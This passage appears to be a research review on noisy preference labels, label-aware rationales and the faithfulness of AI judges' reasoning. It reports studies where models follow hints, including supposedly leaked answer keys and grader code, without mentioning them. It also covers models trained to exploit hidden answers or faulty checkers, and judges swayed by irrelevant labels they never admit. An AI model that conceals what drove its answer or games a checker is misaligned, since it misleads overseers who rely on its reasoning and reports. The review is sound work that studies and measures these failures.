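How much this matters depends on how often labels are wrong. Few datasets come with an error rate, but many come with figures for how often people agree. For HH-RLHF, Wu cites 63% agreement between researchers and annotators. Wu's participants agreed with the dataset's labels only 56.1% of the time on a selection of 300 pairs. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) reports 77% agreement between researchers and annotators in one project, and 72.6% among annotators in another.

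A simple model turns agreement into a rough error rate. Suppose that every pair has one better response and that two people each identify it with probability $a$, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

$$g = a^2 + (1-a)^2, \qquad\text{which gives}\qquad a = \frac{1+\sqrt{2g-1}}{2}$$

for people who do better than chance. At 63% agreement, $a$ is about 0.75, so a quarter of the labels would be wrong. At 72.6%, about 16% would be. Wu gives a lower estimate of 10% to 15% noise for HH-RLHF but does not show how it follows from the 63%.

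The model's weakest assumption is that every pair has one better response. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined MultiPref, a dataset of 10,000 pairs with four annotations each, and classified about 39% of the pairs as having diverging preferences. If one annotator wants a short answer and another wants a thorough one, neither label has to be wrong. Other labels may not record a real preference at all. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often make up an answer on the spot without holding an opinion. When they removed highly inconsistent annotators from a dataset of harm ratings, the majority verdict changed for 18.6% of prompts.

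*Decoding Human Preferences in Alignment* (2025) notes that the two responses in an HH-RLHF pair can differ so subtly that people struggle to guess which was preferred when the labels are hidden. A model that is told the label for such a pair will probably write a rationale that makes the difference sound clearer than it is.

Labels from models also have problems. UltraFeedback's scores come from GPT-4, and *When Data is the Algorithm* (2025) cites 59% to 68% agreement between them and human judgments. It also found that removing pairs with doubtful preference orders improved the trained models on almost all benchmarks.

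*RE-PO* (2025) gives an example from a version of UltraFeedback. The prompt asks for the category of a text, and both responses give the correct number, 13. The rejected response adds a short explanation and stops. The chosen one continues with a long series of unrelated problems, many with wrong answers. RE-PO, a training method that estimates how trustworthy each label is, gave this label only about a 4% chance of being right. A model told that the longer response won could truthfully write that it begins with the correct category and offers additional examples, without mentioning that the examples are unrelated and many of their answers are wrong.

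### The error that a critique exposed

UltraFeedback also contained a scoring bug, which the data company Argilla found in 2023 while preparing a dataset for its model Notus. According to Argilla's *notus-7b-v1* model card, its staff noticed that some of the highest-scoring responses were bad. The written critiques of these responses were highly negative, yet the overall score was usually 10, the maximum. Argilla found the problem in about 2,000 examples.

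When Argilla replaced the overall score with the average of separate ratings for different qualities, the chosen response changed in about 50% of cases. Wu writes that correcting the ratings changed the preferred response in nearly half of all examples, which overstates the effect of the bug. The bug affected far fewer examples, so most of the changes must have come from the difference between the two ways of scoring. A label can therefore depend heavily on how the developers calculate it, even when no score is faulty.

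The critiques helped expose the bug because they didn't match the scores. An explanation can't serve as an independent check on a label if the model was told the label before writing it. If researchers had instead told a model that the response with a score of 10 was better and asked it to explain why, the explanation would probably have matched the score and made the error harder to see.

### What wrong labels do to a reward model

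Developers might hope to notice wrong labels from their effect on training. To test this, Wu swapped the chosen and rejected responses in some of HH-RLHF's 160,800 training pairs, then trained two reward models on the full set. The models had 86 million and 2 billion parameters, both small by current standards. The table shows how much the smaller model's accuracy fell on unaltered test pairs.

| Training labels swapped at random | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) |
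|---|---|
| 10% | 0.9 |
| 20% | 2.5 |
| 30% | 4.5 |
| 50% | 17.4 |

A loss of 0.9 points could easily be mistaken for ordinary variation between training runs, but with a tenth of the labels swapped, the model's preference changed on about 11% of the test pairs. The average lead of the chosen response over the rejected one also shrank faster than accuracy did. For the smaller model, the lead halved when about 16% of labels were swapped, compared with 33% for the larger one.

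Some labels were already wrong before the swaps, and swapping a wrong label corrects it, so the two error rates don't simply add up. If a quarter of the labels were wrong at the start, swapping a random tenth would raise the share of wrong labels to 30%, since $0.25 \times 0.9 + 0.75 \times 0.1 = 0.30$.

Swapping labels on pairs with similar scores can do more harm than swapping them at random. Wu also swapped 30% of the labels in two selected groups of pairs. Swapping those with the largest score differences left most of the reward signal intact and changed the smaller model's preference on 23% of test pairs. Swapping those with the smallest differences nearly destroyed the signal and changed the preference on 40%. Annotators are likely to make more mistakes on close pairs, so real errors may do more damage than the same number of random ones.

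Wu tested how the swaps would affect a model's answers by generating 64 responses to each of 200 prompts and having each reward model select the one it scored highest. A reference reward model, trained on unaltered labels, then scored the selected responses. As the share of swapped labels grew, selection improved the reference score less. At 50%, selection was no better than choosing at random, yet the corrupted reward model's own scores kept rising with the number of responses available. Its rankings also correlated more strongly with response length than the reference model's did.

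The failure at 50% is expected, because labels swapped that often contain no information about the original preferences. The results at smaller rates are more relevant in practice. They suggest that test accuracy won't reveal a moderate number of wrong labels, so developers need another check, and an explaining model that justifies every label won't provide one.

### Giving an explaining model a flipped label

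Researchers often deliberately flip preference labels. *PLC-DPO* (2026), for example, swaps 5% to 30% of the labels in UltraFeedback to test how well training methods work with wrong labels. But no published study seems to have given a model a preference label known to be wrong, asked it to explain that label, and scored the rationale. Just and colleagues came close when they tested opposite rationales, but they paired false reasons with the original labels.

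*Inverse Constitutional AI* (2024) provides the nearest evidence. Its method shows a model labelled pairs and asks it for general principles that would explain the choices. The method then tests the principles on the data and keeps those that best predict the labels. The researchers flipped every label in AlpacaEval, a set of 648 human-labelled pairs, and applied the method to the result.

Without principles, GPT-4o agreed with the flipped labels on 27% of new pairs. With principles drawn from 65 flipped pairs, its agreement rose to 66%. In a larger run, with 324 pairs each for training and testing, the principles raised agreement from 34% to 61%. GPT-4o could therefore describe a reversed preference well enough to apply it to pairs it had not seen. GPT-3.5 Turbo, given the same principles, did no better than chance.

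This is partly reassuring, because a principle such as "choose the less helpful response" describes the flipped data accurately and would alert anyone who read it. But without testing the principles and filtering out those that didn't work, agreement on flipped data was no better than chance. One possible reason is that many of the unfiltered principles were flattering. If a model explains a bad response's win by calling it more helpful, the resulting principle is to choose the more helpful response, which predicts the wrong winner on flipped data. Testing the principle on many pairs can reveal this error, but a rationale for a single pair isn't tested that way.

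A direct test would require few resources. Researchers could use pairs in which one response is demonstrably correct and the other isn't, such as solutions to math problems, along with some pairs that differ only in style. The same model would explain each pair twice, once with the right label and once with the label flipped. Half the prompts would allow the model to say that the label looks wrong, and the rest would use the usual request to explain why the named response is better.

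The math pairs would show whether the model invents errors in the correct solution, ignores the real error in the other one, or rejects the label. The style pairs need a different measure, because a model can often defend either response without saying anything false. For these pairs, researchers could ask readers to guess whether the label had been flipped, first from the rationale alone and then after seeing both responses. The test should also include annotators' own labeling mistakes, since Zuo and colleagues note that randomly flipped labels are often easy to identify.

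Counting objections to flipped labels would not be enough, because a model that objects to everything would score perfectly. Suppose that 20% of labels are wrong, and that the model objects to half of the wrong labels and 10% of the right ones. It would correctly object to 10% of the dataset and mistakenly object to 8%, so about 56% of its objections would be correct. If researchers discarded every pair the model objected to, the share of wrong labels would fall from 20% to about 12%, whereas a model that justified every label would leave it at 20%.

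## Whether reasons written before the verdict are more faithful

A judge that never sees the preference label can't write its rationale to fit that label. It can still write the rationale to fit its own preference, even when the rationale comes before the verdict. For example, a model might settle on response A while reading the pair and then write three paragraphs justifying that choice.

To test for this, researchers usually add something to the prompt that changes the model's answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it.

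### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that an answer suggested by a supposed expert could sway a model even when its step-by-step reasoning never mentioned the suggestion. In 2025, Anthropic ran a similar test on reasoning models, which are trained to write long chains of reasoning before answering. When a hint changed the answer, the reasoning acknowledged the hint 25% of the time for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) summarises both studies and extends the second to 12 open-weight models.

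Each of Young's models answered 498 multiple-choice questions, first without a hint and then with each of six hints that pointed to the same wrong answer. A hint counted as influential if the model switched to the hinted answer, which happened 10,276 times. Claude Sonnet 4 judged that the reasoning openly relied on the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates for individual models ranging from 39.7% to 89.9%. Model size explained little of this variation.

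The kind of hint mattered a good deal. The table leaves out the sixth, which reordered the options and rarely changed an answer.

| What the hint claims | Share acknowledged |
|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata lists this answer as correct | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expects this answer | 77.7% |
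| Someone took this answer from the key without authorization | 79.4% |

Models were least open about the claim that they had already chosen the answer, which resembles the false reports in Wu's experiments with swapped choices.

Models also tended to acknowledge the hint in their reasoning traces, which users often don't see, rather than in their final answers. By a rough keyword count, about 87.5% of the reasoning traces mentioned the hint, but only 28.6% of the final answers did. For OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. A researcher who keeps only a judge's final answer as its rationale would miss most of these mentions.

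Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, ran the test on thirty models in July 2026. It found that every model still followed hints, although Anthropic had written that its recent models no longer did so often enough for the test to be useful. Newer Claude models followed hints less than older ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models followed wrong hints at some of the highest rates and rarely mentioned them. Companies show only a summary of the newest models' reasoning, which may leave out some mentions of the hints.

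Redwood could not reproduce Anthropic's figures for DeepSeek-R1, and this seems to be partly because the results depend on which model does the grading. Claude Opus 4.8 detected far more acknowledgement in R1's reasoning than the older Claude 3 Opus did in the same transcripts, and only the older grader's rate came close to Anthropic's 39%. The published rates are therefore more useful for comparing models within one study than for measuring how often any model discloses its reasons.

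One transcript shows why graders disagree. A mentally competent 87-year-old patient refuses insulin, and the question is what her doctors should do. The hint is leaked grading code that accepts only option B, a court-appointed guardian. In its reasoning, R1 repeatedly concluded that the doctors should respect her refusal, which is option C, but it also noted that the code required B and considered going along with it. The final response carefully compared the four options and recommended a guardian as a safeguard for an isolated patient, without mentioning the code. Opus 4.8 counted the transcript as acknowledging the hint, and Claude 3 Opus did not.

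All thirty models also mentioned wrong hints more often than correct ones. The median gap was 34 percentage points, and it was still 19 after Redwood removed questions that a model sometimes got right without the hint. A plausible explanation is that a correct answer has good reasons behind it, so the model can reason its way there without citing the hint. If the same holds for preferences, a judge's reasoning will be least likely to mention an outside influence when it points to the better response.

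*Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026) describes a study in which Mirtaheri and Belkin used probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to predict whether the model would use a hint. Before the model had written any reasoning, the probes predicted this as well as a language model that read the complete reasoning. Much of the relevant information was therefore present before the first written reason, though this doesn't prove that the answer was already fixed.

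### Measuring when the model commits to an answer

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Rises Too Early*, measure how soon a model commits. After each step of reasoning, they append a marker that ends the reasoning and opens the answer. They then look at the probability $p_t(i)$ that the model gives to each possible next token $i$, a token being a word or part of a word. The model's commitment after step $t$ is

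$$C_t = \sum_i p_t(i)\,\log p_t(i).$$

This is the negative of the entropy. It is zero if the model is certain how its answer will begin, and it falls as the probability spreads over more tokens. Zhang and colleagues plot $C_t$ over the course of the reasoning and use the area under the curve as a score, so a model that commits early scores high.

They tested the score on math and code problems where they could tell that a model had taken a shortcut. In one setting, the prompt said that a Stanford professor thought a certain answer was right. In another, they trained a model on math problems whose index numbers were secretly the answers, until it learned to read them off. In the last, they trained it with a faulty checker that also accepted wrong answers of a certain kind, for example any multiple of five. When there was a hint, they counted a response as a shortcut if the model was right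 with the hint and wrong without it. With the faulty checker, they counted an answer as a shortcut if only that checker accepted it.

Commitment was high early in shortcut responses and rose more gradually in the others. For a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters, a random shortcut scored higher than a random honest solution 78% of the time on math problems with the professor's hint, and 87% with the hidden index numbers. Guessing would give 50%. On code with the professor's hint, the figure was only 64%. GPT-4o, which read the reasoning and looked for signs of cheating, did worse in every setting.

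Zhang and colleagues also asked the models how confident they were. In most settings, their reported confidence was lower when they took a shortcut, so using it to detect shortcuts would have been misleading.

No published study seems to have used this test on preference judges, although it would suit them well because they have only two verdicts. If a judge gives A a probability of 99% after its first sentence, $C_t$ is about −0.08 bits, compared with −1 bit if it gives each response 50%. Researchers could use the test to compare Mahan and colleagues' Rationalizer with a judge trained on its own reasoning, written without seeing the label. The Rationalizer learned from rationales written with the label known, and its repeated judgments nearly always agreed.

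Early commitment to a verdict would not be enough to show that a judge is rationalizing. In the pair about ocean animals, a competent judge might notice at once that only A names exactly two, and the rest of its rationale could still report the real reason. Zhang and colleagues limited this problem by using only difficult math questions. A test of judges would need pairs whose better response is hard to identify, or a way to compare judges on the same pairs.

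Reward models that read only the text are unlikely to detect any of this. When Zhang and colleagues used two leading reward models to accept or reject solutions, the accepted solutions were correct more often than they were honest, by 9.4 percentage points in math and about 7 in code. Attaching a warning to suspected shortcuts narrowed the gap.

### Judges that respond to irrelevant labels

Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Who Never Admits*, applied the hint test to six judges of response pairs. After each response, they added an invented fact about it, such as that it was written in 1950, in 2025, or by an expert. They then swapped the two facts in each pair and measured how much the verdicts changed. The test used 100 pairs of answers to factual questions and 100 pairs of creative writing.

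Swapping the dates changed how often GPT-4o chose the first answer to a factual question by 30 percentage points, but its reasons never mentioned the dates. Claude 3 Haiku's choices on creative writing changed by 71 points, and its reasons never mentioned the dates either. Qwen3-235B mentioned the dates in 57% of its reasons on factual questions but only 5% on creative writing, although the effect on its verdicts was about the same. In *The Silent Judge* (2025), an earlier and smaller version of the study, the reasons never mentioned the added facts.

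These results show that a judge's reasons can omit something that changed its verdict. They are weaker evidence about reasons written before the verdict, because the output format listed the chosen response before the reason. If the judges followed that order, they were explaining verdicts they had already given.

### Locking the evidence before scoring

*Faithful or Fabricated?* (Tapwal, Kumar and Maple, May 2026) tests several ways of ordering the steps in a judge's work. Five small open-weight models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, compared two summaries of the same document under different source labels.

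| Condition | Source labels in the prompt |
|---|---|
| Blind | None |
| Truth | Summary 1 from a language model, summary 2 from traditional software |
| Flip | The same labels, swapped |
| Placebo | Credible-looking badges with no information |
| Reveal-After | The swapped labels first, then the original ones |

In most of the experiments, the same language model had written both summaries as paraphrases of each other, so any label crediting a summary to traditional software was false, and usually neither summary was better. Two people checked 100 of the pairs. One called 94 of them ties, and the other called 92 ties.

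Tapwal and colleagues measured changes in verdicts separately from changes in explanations. For verdicts, they compared each labelled condition with the Blind condition and calculated what share of the movement was towards the summary the label favoured. For explanations, they measured how much the explanation changed, using only pairs where the verdict stayed the same. The second measure can therefore detect a judge that keeps its verdict but changes its reasons to suit the label, which the first would miss.

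The judges worked under three sets of instructions. In free judging, the judge chose a summary and briefly explained why. In criterion-by-criterion judging, it considered accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency. In Proof-Before-Preference, it first wrote notes on each criterion and quoted supporting passages, without giving a verdict. It could not change the notes afterwards, and had to score both summaries from them alone before choosing.

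The table shows counts out of 1,000 comparisons for each judge, first without labels and then with the swapped ones.

| Judge | Free judging: chose summary 1 | By criterion: called a tie | Evidence locked: called a tie |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 540 → 800 | 840 → 210 | 937 → 923 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 470 → 760 | 804 → 200 | 924 → 917 |
| Mistral-7B | 550 → 1,000 | 710 → 71 | 824 → 823 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 460 → 750 | 728 → 97 | 885 → 875 |
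| Zephyr-7B | 510 → 1,000 | 735 → 123 | 897 → 897 |

False labels greatly changed the verdicts in free judging, which never produced a tie. Judging by criterion produced many ties without labels, but most disappeared when the labels were added. With the evidence locked, the labels made almost no difference. The direction of the changes is less clear, because the swapped labels favoured summary 1 according to the appendix but summary 2 according to the main text.

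Locking the evidence could help less than these numbers suggest. A judge that called every pair a tie would be unaffected by labels, and the locked judge called a tie more than 80% of the time. A tie was usually the right answer here, but preference data normally requires a choice, and the main experiments did not test whether a locked judge can still find the better response when there is one.

The poor result for judging by criterion is also hard to interpret, because Tapwal and colleagues describe this method as writing notes and scores before deciding, but the prompt they print calls for the verdict before the explanation. Only the locked method clearly put the reasons before the verdict.

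Explanations changed a lot even when verdicts did not. The reported change was 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale from 0 (identical explanations) to 1 (opposite ones). The scale compares explanations as vectors of numbers, and unrelated vectors score 0.5. A score near 0.8 would mean that two explanations of the same verdict on the same summaries were less alike than two unrelated texts. That is hard to believe, so the numbers may measure something slightly different from the stated formula. On a separate measure, the explanations of Mistral and Llama often leaned towards the label, while those of the other three judges rarely did.

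In the Reveal-After condition, free judges changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts once the labels were corrected, while judges whose evidence was locked changed 5% to 22%. The locked judges also altered their explanations less than the others did when the researchers padded one summary with redundant text instead of changing its label. Tapwal and colleagues give no confidence intervals and did not repeat the runs.

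The labels in these experiments named a summary's source, not the preferred response. A judge can reasonably ignore a source label, but an explaining model is instructed to support the preference label. Locking the evidence might still help an explaining model if it wrote its notes on both responses before learning which one won, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Right verdicts with the wrong reasons

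Some researchers compare a judge's reasons with a reference rationale, without asking what influenced the judge. *R-Align* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user says that a presentation went terribly. Response A is sympathetic and uses bullet points, and response B is a clinical paragraph about anxiety. The judge correctly prefers A, but because the bullet points make it easier to scan, whereas the reason in the reference is A's empathy.

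Lai and colleagues call this spurious correctness. Let $\hat\ell_i$ be the judge's verdict on pair $i$, $\ell_i$ the label, and $m_i$ equal to 1 if the judge's rationale captures the main reasons in the reference and 0 if it doesn't. Then

$$\text{S-Corr} = \frac{\text{number of pairs with } \hat\ell_i = \ell_i \text{ and } m_i = 0}{\text{number of pairs with } \hat\ell_i = \ell_i}.$$

They used it to compare two judges that are almost equally accurate. RRM-32B, the judge from *Reward Reasoning Model*, learned from rewards for matching the label. Qwen3-14B is a general-purpose model less than half its size. Neither had access to the label before giving its reasons.

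| Benchmark | Accuracy: RRM-32B | Accuracy: Qwen3-14B | S-Corr: RRM-32B | S-Corr: Qwen3-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 74.7% | 74.1% | 59.0% | 40.0% |
| RewardBench 2 | 88.5% | 87.9% | 36.7% | 20.1% |
| PPE-Preference | 65.1% | 65.2% | 62.4% | 36.9% |

On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human preferences with written reasons, most of RRM-32B's correct verdicts came with reasons that did not match the human ones. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* also found that judges on HelpSteer3 often paired a correct verdict with a flawed critique, whereas models solving math problems very rarely reached the right answer through invalid reasoning. A judge choosing between two verdicts is more likely to be right by luck than a model solving a math problem.

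Lai and colleagues then trained the same policy, Qwen3-8B, once with each judge supplying the reward. Both rewards rose steadily. The policy trained with Qwen3-14B as judge kept improving on tests of science, coding, instruction following and general tasks, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Lai and colleagues conclude that high spurious correctness drives this kind of failure. But the two judges also differ in size and training, so the comparison can't show that the mismatched reasons were the cause.

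Models that reasoned more before the verdict usually gave better-matched reasons. The thinking version of GPT-5 had a spurious correctness of 11.7% on HelpSteer3, against 20.5% for the chat version, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a small Qwen model showed similar differences. DeepSeek-V3.2 was an exception, as its thinking version had higher rates of spurious correctness on all three benchmarks.

### Rewarding the reasons as well as the verdict

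R-Align is also the name of a training method. Ordinary training gives a judge a reward of 1 whenever its verdict matches the label. R-Align gives that reward only if GPT-OSS-120B also finds that the judge's rationale matches the reference. The judge still writes without access to the label or the reference.

The table compares untrained judges with judges trained in each way. The last column shows the average test score of a Qwen3-8B policy after training with each judge, up from 53.9 before training.

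| Judge | Training reward | HelpSteer3 accuracy | HelpSteer3 S-Corr | Policy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Untrained | 72.9% | 45.8% | 58.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict | 72.9% | 44.6% | 57.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Verdict and reasons | 73.1% | 34.6% | 59.7 |
| Qwen3-14B | Untrained | 74.1% | 40.0% | 59.1 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict | 75.5% | 46.9% | 59.4 |
| Qwen3-14B | Verdict and reasons | 76.3% | 29.2% | 61.7 |

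Rewarding only the verdict made the larger judge more accurate but made its reasons worse. Rewarding the verdict and the reasons together improved both, and led to better policies with judges of each size. The smaller judge's accuracy on HelpSteer3 barely improved, but the policy trained with it scored 2.1 points higher than the one trained with the verdict-only judge.

Lai and colleagues also calculated how well each measure predicts the policy score. The correlation was 0.95 for the share of HelpSteer3 pairs with both the right verdict and matching reasons, but only 0.37 for accuracy. These figures seem to cover just seven judges, and RRM-32B has a large effect on them. For the six judges in the table, the correlations work out at 0.90 and 0.81. Matching reasons still predict the score better, but the gap is much smaller once the one failed policy is left out.

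### References written with the label known

All of these results depend on the reference rationales. RewardBench 2 and PPE-Preference contain labels without reasons, so Lai and colleagues gave Gemini 3 Pro the label and asked it to explain why the preferred response was better. They told the model not to decide the winner itself and, if there were no important differences, to explain how minor ones, such as tone or formatting, justify the label. The references for these two benchmarks were therefore written by a model that knew the label, and they defend it even if it is wrong.

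Gemini 3 Pro had the lowest spurious correctness of any judge, at 5.6% on HelpSteer3, 1.7% on RewardBench 2 and 1.6% on PPE-Preference, but it also graded whether each judge's reasons matched. For its own score, it was in effect comparing reasons it wrote without seeing the label with reasons it wrote after being told the label.

The scoring method also favours Gemini 3 Pro. On PPE-Preference, when Gemini 3 Pro judged without seeing the label, it agreed with the label on only 62.7% of pairs, less often than Qwen3-14B. For the other 37.3%, it wrote references in favour of responses it would have rejected. Spurious correctness counts only the pairs that a judge gets right, so none of these pairs count against Gemini 3 Pro. Other judges may get some of them right, and their reasons must then match arguments that Gemini 3 Pro would not have made without the label.

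Lai and colleagues acknowledge that a pair can have several valid rationales, but think this matters little in practice because strong models from different companies all score well. GPT-5's thinking version, for instance, had a spurious correctness of only 6.9% on PPE-Preference. This suggests that the references aren't specific to Gemini. But models can agree on the best argument for a response without having found the annotator's reason for choosing it.

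Human annotators also checked the grading on 53 HelpSteer3 pairs that Qwen3-14B had judged correctly, deciding whether its rationale matched the reference. Gemini 3 Pro's decisions agreed well with theirs, with an F1 score of 0.90 out of 1. This supports using Gemini 3 Pro to compare two rationales. The check doesn't test whether the references are true, and it includes no pairs from the two benchmarks whose references were written with knowledge of the preferred response.

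HelpSteer3 provides stronger evidence because its references combine three human reviews of each pair, and Gemini 3 Pro was told to treat the reviewers' findings as fact and follow the majority. RRM-32B's reasons still matched the references much less often than Qwen3-14B's, and R-Align training still brought a large improvement, so the main findings don't depend on references written from the label alone. Gemini 3 Pro still influenced the HelpSteer3 references, since it wrote the final text and was told to put objective errors ahead of matters of taste when reviewers disagreed. The reference could therefore easily leave out the reasons of a reviewer who chose a response for its tone. Most of the pairs used to train the R-Align judges came from other datasets, for which Gemini 3 Pro wrote the references from the label alone.

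### A stricter comparison with human reasons

*Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, by Alibaba's Qwen team, bases its measure more closely on what people wrote. The team used GPT-5 to split the human reasons in HelpSteer3 into separate points, leaving out vague ones. Each judge had to list five reasons, each of which could match at most one human point. A judge's score is the average share of human points that its reasons matched.

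In one example, a user wants short advertisements for a product called Tips, with a limit of 100 characters. OpenAI's o3 and o3-mini both chose the response that people preferred. o3's reasons included that the other response exceeded the limit and left out the product's name, and they matched three of the four points people made. o3-mini's reasons included the emoji and headings as strengths, and matched none of the four points.

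Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the human points, although R-Align's grader rated Gemini 3 Pro's reasons as matching the reference in 94% of its correct HelpSteer3 verdicts. The two scores measure different things, since R-Align requires only that a rationale capture the decisive reasons. A judge can evidently meet that looser standard while missing most of what the human reviewers wrote. The Qwen team's scores hardly changed when a different model did the matching. Lai and colleagues don't report this check for their benchmark results.

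Training on verdicts alone lowered the share of recovered points from 25.1% to 21.1%, while rewarding reasons as well raised it to 37.2%. Before training, 17.8% of individual reasons contained praise for one response but no comparison with the other. That share rose to 62.0% after training on verdicts alone and fell close to zero after training that also rewarded reasons.

This casts doubt on the idea that keeping the label out of the prompt prevents rationalization. These judges never saw the label, yet rewarding correct verdicts taught them to write the kind of one-sided praise one would expect from a model that knew the winner. The Qwen team suspects that such a judge often picks the winner first and then praises it. The judges' wording is consistent with that suspicion, but confirming it would take a test like Zhang and colleagues'.

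### A matching rationale can still be unfaithful

Comparing a rationale with a reference mainly tests whether the rationale is sound, because neither text records what caused the verdict. If the reference is accurate and complete, a match is good evidence that the judge's reasons are true and support its choice.

A match is much weaker evidence of faithfulness. In the example about the presentation, if the judge did prefer A for its bullet points, its rationale is faithful, but R-Align counts it as spurious. If another judge prefers A because it comes first but writes about empathy, R-Align counts its rationale as correct. Rewarding the match could teach a judge to write the expected reasons without changing how it decides.

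The training results suggest that the judges learned more than how to write better reasons, since that alone would not have changed their verdicts. Qwen3-14B became more accurate than it did when trained on verdicts alone, and it gave the policy better rewards, which depend only on its verdicts. Learning to look for the right features may have improved its choices. These results don't show whether the reasons in any one rationale produced its verdict, and Con-J's rationales became less consistent with its verdicts during training even as it grew more accurate.

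The Qwen team saw a more extreme case when it rewarded a judge only for matching human reasons and not for its verdict. The judge began to give verdicts that contradicted the reasons it had just written.

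## Whether these rationales can show what a reward signal rewards

An auditor might read a thousand rationales and find that most of them praise accuracy. There are three reasonable views on whether this shows that the training rewards accuracy.

The most trusting view is that the rationales are a usable record of what the reward signal rewards. People usually prefer a response for some visible quality, and a capable model that knows which response won will often name it. This view is strongest when the rationales are part of the training. Just and colleagues trained a policy to reproduce its rationales, and its answers became much shorter when those rationales mentioned conciseness. Anyone who read those rationales would have learned that the training encouraged shorter answers.

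A more cautious approach is to treat each rationale as a hypothesis. Using the label to come up with possible reasons is sensible, and a reason can be correct even if the model that wrote it knew which response was preferred. A rationale becomes evidence once someone tests it on data that wasn't used to write it.

Sceptics give a rationale almost no weight, because the model would have written an equally good one if told that the other response was preferred. An observation supports a claim only if it would be less likely if the claim were false.

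Which view fits best depends on whether the auditor wants to know why annotators chose as they did, what patterns the dataset contains, or what a trained reward model responds to.

### What a single rationale adds

The sceptical argument is easiest to assess with numbers, and the ones here are invented. Suppose an auditor is 70% sure that a label is right. The explaining model writes a convincing rationale for 95% of right labels and 85% of wrong ones. After reading a convincing rationale, the auditor should believe that the label is right with probability

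$$\frac{0.70 \times 0.95}{0.70 \times 0.95 + 0.30 \times 0.85} = \frac{0.665}{0.920} \approx 0.72.$$

The convincing rationale has raised the auditor's confidence by two percentage points. An unconvincing one would change it much more, lowering it to $0.035/0.080$, or 44%, but only 8% of rationales would be unconvincing.

The result depends almost entirely on how often the model writes convincing rationales for wrong labels. If it did so for only 20% of them, a convincing rationale would raise the auditor's confidence from 70% to 92%. Researchers could measure this rate for any explaining model by giving it deliberately flipped labels. Until they do, an auditor can't know whether a convincing rationale should raise their confidence by 2 percentage points or by 22.

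The calculation concerns whether the label is right, not why the annotator chose it. The sceptics have an even stronger case about the annotator's reasons, because a model given only the response pair and the label gets the same prompt whatever those reasons were. Asking the annotator is better but still imperfect, since Wu's participants justified choices they had not made.

Reading a thousand rationales doesn't show what a reward signal rewards if the explaining model has the same tendencies in all of them. Suppose 60% of its rationales cite accuracy when it gets the recorded labels, and 58% do when the labels are reversed. The 60% then mostly reflects the model's tendency to cite accuracy regardless of which response is labeled as preferred.

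### Turning explanations into tested principles

*Inverse Constitutional AI* is a good example of the hypothesis approach because it uses label-told explanations only as a source of ideas. It looks for a short list of principles that lets a language model reproduce the labels in a dataset. This reverses constitutional AI, in which developers write the principles and a model then uses them to judge responses.

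The method has five steps:

1. A model sees one pair at a time with its label and proposes principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". By default, it gets two different prompts for each pair, to widen the range of ideas.
2. An algorithm groups principles with similar meanings.
3. The algorithm picks one principle at random from each group and drops the rest.
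4. A model that doesn't see the labels applies each remaining principle to the pairs. It decides whether the principle favours the first response, favours the second or is irrelevant.
5. The researchers compare these votes with the labels. They discard principles that don't help, along with those that apply to less than 10% of the pairs, and rank the others by right votes minus wrong ones.

A principle that applies to 400 pairs and favours the preferred response in 250 of them scores $250 - 150 = 100$. An empty restatement such as "select the better response" gains nothing from the label given to the first model, because the model in step 4 has to determine which response is better without that label.

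The researchers first tried the method on labels they made from arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. The principles it found often closely matched the real rules. This is the clearest evidence that the method can recover the reasons behind labels, though the rules were simple and each dataset had only 30 pairs. The flipped AlpacaEval labels were a harder test, which the method passed only with its testing and filtering steps.

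On the original AlpacaEval labels, the principles didn't improve GPT-4o's agreement with people, which was already high. When a judge and the annotators have similar preferences, overall agreement can't show whether the principles are good, though the votes for each principle are still informative.

The researchers also used the method to look for biases. They generated 400 principles from 1,000 pairs, picked out the suspicious ones by hand and tested them on about 13,000 pairs from three datasets. The first number in each table cell is how often the principle favoured the preferred response when it applied, and the number in brackets is the share of pairs to which it applied.

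| Principle: select the response that... | AlpacaEval | Chatbot Arena | PRISM |
|---|---|---|---|
| is overly lengthy | 52.2% (80.4%) | 57.1% (97.1%) | 57.7% (96.9%) |
| has a numbered list | 73.4% (12.2%) | 62.3% (45.5%) | 71.6% (17.7%) |
| puts neutrality before information | too few pairs | 40.8% (10.2%) | 58.0% (46.2%) |

The 57.1% for length is very unlikely to be due to chance, because it comes from about 5,000 pairs in Chatbot Arena, where users compare the answers of two models. But the shorter response won in over 40% of those pairs. If the rationale for one pair is that the winner was more thorough, the overall pattern makes it only slightly more believable.

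The researchers say that their principles correlate with the labels but may not be what the annotators had in mind. Several lists of principles might fit the same data equally well. The researchers also examined why people born in one region seemed to like the model Mistral 7B, and the principles suggested that these people preferred concise answers. They drew those principles from 30 pairs and tested them on the same pairs, so this explanation is still closer to a hypothesis than a finding.

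### Rubrics that pass a test on their own pair

Several newer methods show a model the preference label and ask it to write a rubric, a list of criteria for judging responses to a particular prompt. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write hard rules, which come from explicit instructions in the prompt, and principles, which cover broader qualities such as sound reasoning. The same model then judges the pair again with the rubric in its prompt, and the researchers keep the rubric only if the verdict matches the label.

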